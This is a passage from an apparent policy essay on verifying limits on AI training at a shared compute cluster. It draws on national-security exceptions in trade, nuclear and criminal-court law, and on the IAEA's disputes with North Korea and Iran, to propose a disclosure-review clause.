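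A would also need to be sure that the monitoring equipment did nothing else. If Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays without finding the antennas. A might insist on building the equipment itself, but the body would then worry that A had rigged the answers. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing can meet the standard against a determined state.

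Deleting the log after each answer would reduce the risk from future analysis, but it would also prevent the body from checking an old answer if an informer came forward.

### Moving military work out of the shared cluster

A and its partners could instead keep the ministry out of the cluster from the start. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at sites that hold few other secrets. In their account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information.

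If the ministry did not share the cluster, the partners could show inspectors the full log, the network and the outage records with much less risk to A's defence. X and Y would still have commercial secrets to protect. Their racks might be less attractive to an enemy, though Iran's attacks disrupted banks and delivery apps along with anything military.

The ministry would still need somewhere to house its 10,000 chips. If it put them in a military building that inspectors could not enter, it could complete a banned run unseen. X could also train a model openly in H and give the ministry a copy to develop further. The body could monitor the cluster closely but could not see into the place where a government was most likely to hide a banned run.

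Separating military from civilian computing would also reverse current practice. Kahn writes that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations has largely vanished. The Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a $9 billion programme, and news organisations have reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets in Iran. If X sold the ministry access to a model running on X's own racks, military work would return to the shared cluster under a civilian company's name.

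### Lighter rules for sensitive clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has lighter rules for military sites. These would protect the layout of the ministry's rooms, which an inspector might memorise. But they also rely more on automated checks, which could expose more about when jobs run, because a monitor records activity all year rather than only during an inspector's visit.

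The arrangement would also leave tampering harder to detect. Fewer visits would give the ministry more time to bypass a sensor or connect undeclared chips, and X would have a reason to run its most doubtful work under the ministry's account. A treaty could limit how many chips each state may put under the lighter rules. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to take at least 30 days at 40% of peak speed, the limit would have to be

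10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 960 chips

A's ministry has ten times as many, and would probably refuse to give up nine tenths of them.

How much doubt to accept at such sites is as much a political decision as a technical one. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Governments negotiating over AI might similarly exclude military clusters.

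### Inspectors from states without frontier laboratories

A state might share more with inspectors whose governments had little use for its secrets. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published by the Australian think tank in September 2026, recommends that states without frontier AI laboratories take the lead in verification. Inspectors from a state with such laboratories might be lenient with those laboratories, or use a visit to study a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier models, and it already has a government office that works on nuclear and chemical verification.

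The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust Australia equally, because Australia is an American ally. If A were China, it would have to assume that anything an Australian inspector learned about the ministry might reach the Pentagon. Inspectors from a state with no close military ties to either side would be safer for A, but that state might have fewer people able to recognise a disguised training run.

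The Iraq case suggests that choosing an inspection body's leaders by nationality is not enough to prevent spying. UNSCOM's two chairmen came from Sweden and Australia, and by Gellman's account neither knew about the antennas. UNSCOM needed technical help from governments, and the United States sent intelligence officers. A UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That would weaken governments' hold over inspectors, though an intelligence service could still recruit one.

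An AI inspectorate would probably need equipment and engineers from the United States or China too. It could let experts from both countries take each monitoring device apart before installation, since each country would have reason to look for any antenna the other had hidden. Inspectors from other states could then install the devices in the ministry's rooms, so that neither country's experts had to go inside.

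## Who decides whether a national security claim is valid

Suppose the body demands the ministry's job records and A refuses, saying that disclosure would harm its security. Under some treaties, A alone decides whether it may refuse, because those treaties don't cover its defence sites. Under others, A decides, but a court can review whether it did so honestly. Under a few, a judge reads the secret documents in private and can overrule A.

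### Sites that the treaty never covers

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States had no duty to accept IAEA inspections, but it agreed to some and later signed an Additional Protocol that gave inspectors wider access. Congress called this arrangement "completely voluntary" in the U.S. Code's *Findings*. The United States kept a national security exclusion that lets it withhold access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to "locations or information associated with such activities", according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis.

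The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the exclusion as covering "only instances" in which an inspection would have that result. No court is responsible for enforcing this seemingly narrow limit, although one could in principle test whether an inspection would expose such an activity. Congress also decided some cases in advance. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* bars the government from declaring any present or former Defense or Energy department site of direct national security significance, or from letting the IAEA inspect it. Because such a site never appears in a declaration, inspectors may not know that the government has refused them access.

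If an AI treaty used the same words, it would exempt the ministry's 10,000 chips and might exempt much of the rest of the cluster. The shared job log is arguably information associated with the ministry's work, and the building is a location associated with it, so one defence tenant could take all 100,000 chips out of the treaty. A rule modelled on Euratom's defence exclusion, which applies to the nuclear material rather than the building, would exempt fewer chips.

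Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), the president alone decides whether a chemical inspection "may pose a threat" to American national security, and can then refuse it at any facility in the country, private or military. The word "may" means that a possible threat is enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no matching exception. It lets a state shield equipment and papers from inspectors but not refuse them entry altogether, and it forbids reservations to its articles. A president who used this power would therefore comply with American law but probably breach the treaty, and other members could pass the same law.

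The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a company. The use must be exclusive, so if X sells a model to both the public and A's ministry, the act still covers the public version but not a copy that only the ministry uses. A government also cannot always avoid EU law by invoking national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered telecoms companies to hand over data to its intelligence agencies, because the order placed duties on private companies.

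The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, exempts more. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely, and a state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law. "Related to" would exclude far more than "exclusively" does, because almost everything on a shared cluster relates to the ministry's work in some way. No court rules on the convention's limits either, since its members settle disputes by negotiation or other means they choose.

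### Clauses under which a state judges for itself

A treaty can cover military sites and still let each state decide when to withhold something. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. The Jean Monnet Program's trade law teaching materials, *Security Exceptions* (2025), reproduce the text. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations". Lawyers call a clause self-judging if the state's own opinion settles whether it applies.

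The first WTO panel to interpret this clause heard a complaint by Ukraine. From 2016, Russia had made lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan enter through Belarus, and had banned some of the goods. Russia cited Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to examine its claim. Russia would say only that an emergency had arisen in 2014. When the panel wanted more detail, Russia described a "hypothetical" country with unrest on its neighbour's border and refugees crossing, to avoid revealing information it said it could not disclose.

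The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), rejected the argument that the clause was an "incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". The panel divided the claim into parts and gave Russia more freedom on some than on others:

- The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It found one, relying on UN resolutions and on the sanctions that other countries had imposed.
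- Russia could define its own essential security interests, but in good faith. It could not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security one.
- The measures had to be a plausible way to protect those interests.
- If they were, Russia alone decided whether they were necessary.

The WTO panel ruled for Russia, calling its explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war that the security interests were obvious. It added that a state further from armed conflict would have to explain itself in more detail. In 2020 another panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia and partly rejected its claim. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible link between the country's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

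The Russian case is encouraging for an AI body because the panel reviewed a security claim without seeing any secret documents. Under the same test, A could easily defend withholding a ministry's hourly job times during a war, but it would struggle to explain in peacetime why X's training code for a public chatbot was an essential security interest.

These cases concerned states' actions, but GATT has a separate rule for demands for records or other information. Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The paragraph lists no circumstances for a panel to check. Russia also relied on it when Ukraine demanded a fuller explanation. According to *The Concept of National Security*, no panel has yet defined how the right to withhold information fits with a panel's power to review a claim. An AI treaty that copied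 the paragraph would give every partner something close to a veto over disclosure.

### When the losing state rejects the ruling

In December 2022, four WTO panels ruled against the United States over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Third World Network, a group that follows trade talks for developing countries, reports that the panels found that the tariffs broke GATT and that Article XXI, GATT's security exception, did not excuse them. The Office of the US Trade Representative replied the same day that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" (USTR, 2022).

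The United States avoided having to change the tariffs by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments for years. A law firm's note, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, says that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely. An AI treaty with a right of appeal would need a rule that the first decision takes effect while an appeal is pending, or a state could stall the decision in the same way.

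The United States now wants to remove WTO panels' power to review national security claims. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks WTO members to agree that each state decides for itself both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel could then do no more than "note the invocation". If the same rule applied to the cluster in H, the body's reviewer could only record A's refusal.

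The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024 but offered other states a way to seek compensation. As *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) recounts, a state that lost trade could bring a "non-violation" claim, which does not require alleging that anyone broke a rule. The Trump administration's 2026 paper does not mention such claims. They would suit disclosure poorly anyway, because a panel can estimate an exporter's losses from a tariff but cannot put a value on a log that nobody has read.

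### What the International Court of Justice required of France

A dispute between Djibouti and France is closer to the problem in H, because one state refused to hand over a file. Bernard Borrel, a French judge who worked in Djibouti, died there in 1995. In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge asked France for the 35-volume record of the French investigation into his death. A 1986 treaty between the two states promised "the widest measure" of legal assistance, but Article 2(c) let a state refuse if it considered that helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

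The French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents. France later said that the file had about 25 such notes and that information from them appeared throughout it, so nobody could just take them out. Djibouti received only a letter from the French ambassador saying that France was "not in a position to comply".

In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that Article 2(c) gave France very wide discretion, but that France still had to use it in good faith and for a reason the treaty allowed. Without reading the file, the Court found that the French judge's reasons for refusing to share it met that standard. It accepted the refusal even though it admitted that her decision did not make clear why France could not send part of the file with passages blacked out. Judge Keith, a member of the Court, observed in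 *Declaration of Judge Keith* that this reasoning showed how limited the Court took its power of review to be.

France did lose on another point, because Article 17 of the treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal and the ambassador's letter gave none. France said it had sent an earlier letter citing Article 2(c), but could not prove that the letter was delivered. The ICJ held that a bare reference to the article would not have been enough anyway. A brief explanation would have let France show its good faith, and might have let Djibouti change its request to avoid the problem.

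Winning on this point did little for Djibouti, because the Court treated the duty to give reasons and the right to refuse as separate. France kept its right to refuse even though it had broken its duty to give reasons. The Court remarked that the two states would have linked them in the treaty if they had wanted to. The drafters of an AI treaty can do so by stating that a refusal without reasons has no effect.

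### Letting one judge read the documents

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went much further in 1997. While it was preparing to try Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, a judge ordered Croatia and its defence minister to produce military documents. Croatia replied that each state determines its own security needs and that the tribunal could not question its judgment.

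The Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that it could issue binding orders to states, but not to ministers or other officials acting for them. It also held that states had no blanket right to withhold evidence on security grounds. War crimes trials depend on military documents, so a state with such a right could stop a trial at will. An AI treaty that covered military computing would face the same difficulty, because the logs a state withheld would often be the only evidence of whether it had complied.

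The chamber then suggested how a state could protect real secrets. A single judge would read the documents in a closed hearing, with only the state present and no transcript. The state would supply its own certified translations, so that no outside translator needed to see the originals. The judge would return anything irrelevant, or whose relevance mattered less than the state's legitimate security concerns. The state could black out parts of the rest if a senior official explained why in a signed statement.

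For one or two exceptionally delicate documents of little relevance, a state acting in good faith could refuse even this. The responsible minister would then have to sign a statement confirming that he had read the document himself. The statement would also have to describe the document's general content, explain why it hardly mattered to the trial, and give the main reasons for secrecy. If the judge found the statement unconvincing, the tribunal could formally find that the state had broken its duty and report it to the UN Security Council, but it could not impose a penalty itself.

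The ICTY also limited its own demands. A request had to identify specific documents rather than broad categories, explain their relevance, avoid excessive work and allow enough time to comply. An AI body would normally struggle to meet the first condition, because it cannot name a file it has never seen. Commitments solve much of this problem, because the body can ask for the record behind a particular hash.

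The decision is an imperfect model for two reasons. The tribunal's power came from a Security Council resolution that bound every UN member, while an AI body would have only the powers in its treaty. Croatia also did not open its archives promptly. Much of the new evidence in Blaškić's appeal emerged after Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, died in December 1999. In 2004 the appeal judges cut Blaškić's sentence from 45 years to nine. Evidence that helped him had been kept secret, and an AI body might likewise wrongly suspect a developer because a government was withholding the records that would clear the developer.

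States regained some of this authority when they wrote the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998. Article 72 applies when disclosure would harm a state's security "in the opinion of that State". The state must first try to reach an agreement with the court, which might, for example, narrow the request, find another source, accept a summary or hold a closed hearing. If that fails, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless giving them would reveal the secret.

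If a state still refuses a request for its documents, the judges can hold more closed hearings but cannot order the state to produce the documents. If the state is not meeting its obligations, they can report it to the court's members, or to the Security Council if the Council sent them the case. They can also infer at trial that a fact did or did not exist. They can order disclosure only in other situations, such as when someone else already has the evidence. This matters for pooled clusters because a private operator will often have A's records.

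### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

A court that cannot obtain a document may still decide what it probably contained. Lawyers call this an adverse inference when the court's conclusion goes against the party that withheld the document.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) declined to draw an adverse inference from a state's refusal to produce documents in its first case. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. To determine whether the ships had been passing innocently or threatening Albania, the Court asked Britain for the naval orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. In 1949, the Court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed, and it found the October passage lawful. Croatia later cited this case in its own defence before the International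 Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The tribunal replied that the ICJ's rules only allowed the ICJ to ask for documents, while states had a duty to obey the ICTY.

The Court was tougher on Albania in the Corfu Channel judgment. It reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents a victim from getting direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and lookouts on its coast would have seen anyone laying mines, so the Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. In H, the body could similarly conclude that an operator with cameras in every room must have known about 10,000 chips running for a month.

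WTO judges stated the rule more firmly in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising exports of small airliners, and Canada refused to give the panel details of how a state agency had financed one sale, citing commercial confidentiality rather than defence. The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer, and that a panel could infer from a refusal that the missing information would have hurt the party withholding it. It described such inferences as an ordinary part of weighing evidence, not a punishment. But the panel had drawn none, and the Appellate Body let that stand, although it said it might well have decided otherwise.

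How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent party would also refuse. Suppose the body thinks there is a 10% chance that the ministry ran a banned job. A guilty ministry would withhold its log 95% of the time, and an innocent one 80% of the time, because the log is so sensitive. After a refusal, the chance of guilt is

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12

The refusal has told the body almost nothing. Now suppose that A could show the log to one trusted reviewer instead, and that only 10% of innocent ministries would still refuse:

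(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.51

These figures are invented, but the difference between them is the best argument for closed review. Giving states a safe way to answer protects honest ones and makes any remaining refusals much more suspicious. Even then, a 51% chance is far from proof, so the body should draw an inference from a refusal only where other evidence, such as power readings, supports it.

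### When the secret belongs to another state

In all these cases, the state that claimed secrecy was answering for its own conduct or its own papers. On a pooled cluster, a state's secrets may be in records that someone else holds in another country. Suppose A's ministry pays to use a finished model made by Y, the developer from B. Y runs the model on its own racks in H and stores the ministry's questions and the model's answers. The body suspects that Y is secretly training a new model on those racks, and demands Y's records for March. B and H don't object, but A says the records contain its military secrets.

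A does not own those racks, has no authority over Y and is not under suspicion. If A had no say, however, no defence ministry would buy services on a shared cluster. If every partner could object to every record, disclosure would seldom succeed. With three states that each object 30% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

A developer could also increase its chances by looking for a friendly government to object on its behalf.

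The wording of self-judging clauses seems to rule this out, because a state may consider only *its own* security. But B could argue that if Y exposed A's secrets, A would stop sharing intelligence with B, which would harm B's security too. The British government used this argument in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. It wanted to keep seven paragraphs of a judgment secret because they summarised American intelligence reports on his treatment. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered their publication, mainly because an American court had already made similar findings public. The judges accepted that intelligence agencies expect to control the information they share, but did not treat this as an absolute rule of law. Parliament changed the law in 2013 to make such disclosures much harder.

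Article 73 of the International Criminal Court's statute offers a clearer rule. If the court asks a member for a document that another state gave it in confidence, the member must seek that state's consent. If the state that supplied the document is also a member, it must either consent or settle the matter with the court under Article 72. If it is not a member and refuses, the court does not get the document. Under this rule, B could not withhold a document just because the secret belonged to A, and A would have to defend the secrecy itself. But a state outside the treaty could veto the disclosure of any document it had supplied in confidence.

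The partners in H could close that gap by refusing to rent chips or sell services to any government that had not accepted the treaty's review procedure. The body must also be careful about promising confidentiality. In 2008 the International Criminal Court halted its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents by promising to keep them confidential. Most came from the UN, and at first even the judges could not read them. The case resumed only after the UN agreed to let the judges see its documents. If A gave the body a log on similar terms, nobody could use it to check a claim by A.

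Article 73 covers documents that one state gave another, and many records on a cluster are different, because a company creates them while serving a government. The treaty could sort them by whose information they contain:

| Record | Who creates it | Who may claim secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's questions and files | A's ministry | A |
| The model's answers to the ministry | Y | A |
| Y's training code | Y | B, if it has a security reason of its own |
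| The operator's job log | Operator | A, for the ministry's entries only |
| Chip inventory and total electricity use | Operator | Nobody |

The last row would give A less protection than it wants, since a rival can learn something even from a chip count. But without that row, the body could not check whether the other records were complete.

### A clause for pooled clusters

The drafters could combine these rules in a clause of six parts:

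1. Whoever holds a record must preserve it from the moment the body demands it, and must immediately send a hash if the body does not already have one. A claim of secrecy does not suspend this duty.
2. Only a state may claim secrecy, and only over its own information. A company or government that receives a demand for another state's information must tell that state within 24 hours and may not refuse on its behalf.
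3. The state has 72 hours from the demand to make its claim. A minister who has read the record must sign a statement that identifies the sensitive parts, the harm expected, and why removing those parts or supplying a summary would not prevent it. A claim without reasons has no effect.
4. A reviewer reads the whole record in a closed session, checks it against the hash and keeps no copy. The partners agree on a list of reviewers before the cluster opens. Citizens of the claiming state, the host state, the holder's home state and the state that requested the inquiry may not serve in that case.
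5. Within five days, the reviewer orders release, orders release in part or upholds the claim. The decision takes effect at once, even if someone appeals.
6. If the reviewer upholds the claim, the state has two days to supply other evidence on the same question. If it supplies none, the body may draw an adverse inference on that question, provided that other evidence supports it.

In the dispute over Y's records for March, A's minister would have to explain why the ministry's questions were sensitive, which should be easy. The reviewer would probably uphold the claim for the questions and answers but release the times at which Y's chips were busy. As substitute evidence, A could let inspectors put power probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's on Y's racks to look for training, though these would show only what Y did from then on. To check March, the reviewer could read the stored records and report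 only whether they accounted for Y's chip-hours.

If that left information missing, the body should draw an adverse inference only against the party that could have supplied it, so that Y is not penalized for A's silence or A presumed guilty because of Y's incomplete accounts.

The deadlines add up to ten days. In that time the whole cluster could do

4 × 10¹⁹ × 864,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 35 times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The clause can therefore preserve evidence of a banned run but is too slow to stop one.

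A would object most to the third part, because it could lose a real secret if a minister was late or careless. The partners could soften the rule by sending the record to the reviewer in such cases instead of to the body. The reviewers would also need to understand the records. A retired judge could weigh a minister's statement but might not notice a training run in a job log, so each reviewer would probably need an engineer. A would then have to trust two people instead of one.

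### The sovereignty objection

The strongest opponents of such a clause would say that no outsider should rule on a state's defence. The United States argues in its 2026 paper that governments alone have the right and responsibility to protect their essential security, and that these questions are political rather than legal. It adds that ruling on them is futile because no government will give up a measure it considers vital. The history of the steel tariffs supports this last point. Opponents can also object on democratic grounds that voters can remove a minister who misjudges a threat but not a reviewer.

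Part of the reply is that a state uses its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty. The ICJ's predecessor held in 1923 that the right to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. In that case, Germany had refused to let a ship carrying munitions through the Kiel Canal, despite a treaty that opened the canal to all nations at peace with Germany. State A need not join the disclosure treaty or put its ministry in a shared building. If it does both, B and H have relied on its promise, and they also have security interests in knowing what runs on their machines.

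Review is also less of a threat than the objection suggests. Russia and France both kept what they wanted to keep under review. Under the clause for H, the reviewer would decide only whether one record was secret enough to withhold, not how A should defend itself. Without review, A's rivals could also withhold records by citing national security, and A would have to accept their claims.

A right that every state formally holds may also favour powerful states. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, argues that fully self-judging trade exceptions would give industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use. Something similar could happen in H. If A were by far the largest partner, it could withhold records whenever it liked, while B and H might fear losing A's chips if they did the same.

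The United States is less tolerant of secrecy by other governments. In the same paper, it complains that 113 WTO members, more than two thirds of the membership, had not reported their subsidies for 2025 by the last committee meeting of that year. It says that naming and shaming has failed, and proposes that states that do not report should face a proportionate disadvantage after a chance to correct the omission. The paper does not extend this principle to security matters, but the sixth part of the clause works in much the same way.

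None of this would persuade a government that expects the reviewer to leak. The United States kept its defence sites out of nuclear inspections that it had volunteered for, and it would almost certainly demand the same exemption for AI. B and H would then have to choose between a cluster without A's ministry and one that is partly closed to inspection. If they accepted the exclusion, they could at least limit it to named racks rather than "associated" information, so that the rest of the log stayed open.

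## What follows when a partner refuses

A reviewer can order A to release the ministry's log, but A may still refuse, and the body has no police to enforce the order. Before the body can put pressure on anyone, it has to establish which state has broken a duty, and that can be hard on a pooled cluster.

### Who is answerable

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN group of legal experts, finished in 2001. Courts treat much of them as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. Article 47 allows an injured state to pursue any of the states responsible for the same wrongful act, though it cannot recover more than its loss. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another to break a rule binding on both.

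A company's conduct normally counts as its home state's only if the state directed or controlled it. If A told X to withhold its keys, A would be responsible for the refusal itself. If X withheld them against A's wishes, A would be responsible only for failing to make X comply.

The Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations would matter if the three states had built the cluster as a treaty organisation like CERN. Under the articles, the organisation would be responsible for its own refusals, and its members would not be responsible just because they belonged to it. English law has a similar rule. In 1989 the House of Lords held that creditors of the International Tin Council, which had run out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds, could not sue its member states for the debts. But under Article 61, a state is still responsible if it uses an organisation to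 escape its own duties, as A would be if it got the organisation to hide a log that A had promised to disclose.

### When the responsible state is not in court

The International Court of Justice can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and under the Monetary Gold rule it will not decide a claim if it would first have to judge a state that is not a party to the case. The rule comes from a dispute over gold that German troops took from Rome in 1943, which belonged to Albania's national bank. Italy later claimed the gold as compensation, because Albania had nationalised the bank and wiped out Italian shareholdings. Britain wanted it towards the damages Albania owed for the Corfu Channel mines. Italy sued Britain, France and the United States, which controlled the gold. In 1954 the Court declined to decide Italy's claim, because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania,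 which was not a party, had wronged Italy.

A later case limits the rule in a way that suits pooled clusters. Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru until 1968. Nauru later sued Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining, and Australia objected that the Court could not judge it without judging its two partners. The Court rejected the objection in 1992 because, although a finding against Australia might have implications for the other two, the Court did not need to decide their responsibility first. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand contributed.

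If A had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, a claim that H helped A break the treaty would probably fail, because the Court would first have to find that A had broken it. A claim that H failed to release the operator's log could still go ahead, because H itself owed that duty.

### A training run split three ways

Imagine a treaty under which states must report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. X from A, Y from B and a third developer, Z from H, train one model in turn on the cluster. Each does 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passes a checkpoint to the next:

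3 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Each share takes about 12 days on the whole cluster. If the treaty only requires each state to report large runs by its own developers, nobody has broken it. Three partners could reach almost 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP this way without reporting anything.

If all three states had a joint duty to report the project's total, they would have to report this project, because it is 20% over the threshold. But whether each state had breached that duty would depend on the others' records. If A refused to disclose X's share, the body could prove only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B and H would be in breach only if X had done more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they might not know whether it had. B could also invoke the Monetary Gold rule if A was outside the court's jurisdiction. The court might answer that it can find the size of X's run without ruling on A's conduct, but B would still have delayed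 the case by months.

The drafters could avoid most of this by requiring each state to report the total for any project its developers join, and to bar those developers from projects whose earlier records they cannot get. B would then break the treaty by letting Y continue from a checkpoint of unknown history, whatever A had done, and a court could rule on B's breach without judging A.

The body would still have to prove that the three runs belonged to one project. The hash of X's last checkpoint should match the hash of the file Y started from. Y could defeat this check by changing a single parameter, so a secure facility would have to compare the models themselves.

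### North Korea in 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but its inspection agreement did not take effect until April 1992. The country declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had separated all the plutonium from reactor fuel in one operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that there had been several operations. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match".

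Producing a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the inspectors looked for the waste. In September 1992 two officials visited a building at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed earth, trees and shrubs covering what looked like a waste store elsewhere at Nyongbyon.

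In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection in North Korea, its first such demand for an undeclared site. Special inspections let the agency go beyond the places open to routine visits when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on a third party's information, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that a military label does not exempt a site, and offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

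| Date in 1993 | Days after the request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 0 | The IAEA requests both sites and more records |
| 25 February | 16 | Its Board calls access "essential and urgent" |
| 12 March | 31 | North Korea gives notice that it is leaving the NPT |
| 1 April | 51 | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |
| 11 May | 91 | The Council calls on North Korea to comply |
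| 11 June | 122 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal a day before it takes effect |

The Council's resolution carried no penalty. In August North Korea let inspectors do only part of their work at the sites it had declared. At talks in September it demanded that the agency admit its "injustice" and rescind the resolutions against North Korea, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

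In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been. That destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA then suspended most of its technical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency. An American offer of fuel oil and two new reactors worked better. In return, North Korea froze its plutonium plants from 1994 until 2002, but it tested a bomb in 2006.

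The IAEA did most things right in the North Korean case. It had physical evidence before making its demand, and the Board referred the case 51 days later. But the agency had very little that North Korea wanted or feared losing, and the whole cluster in H could do 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 51 days.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

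Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with nuclear inspectors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that inspectors now needed approval from the Supreme National Security Council to visit a site. Iranian state television, quoted by DW, said the suspension would last until certain conditions were met, including the security of nuclear facilities and scientists. Iran did not leave the NPT, and its foreign minister said it remained committed to both the treaty and its inspection agreement, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

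In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November. In February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that such inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". The IAEA accepted that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

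Iran's argument has some force, because inspectors' reports on what survived would be useful to anyone planning another strike. The argument is weaker for sites that nobody had bombed. Thirteen declared facilities escaped the June 2025 attacks, but the agency got into only the Bushehr power plant in the months covered by its June 2026 report. Meanwhile, satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium.

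The Board took much longer over Iran than over North Korea. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts that the Board should have reported its June 2025 finding to the Security Council but put this off at successive meetings to give Iran more time. It voted for the referral on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action unlikely. In 454 days the cluster in H could do almost 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for about sixteen runs the size of X's.

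The stand-off continued at the Board's November meeting, where four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and the agency's head reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). The agency has suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

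Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this would be enough for ten weapons, by an IAEA measure, if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of it is left.

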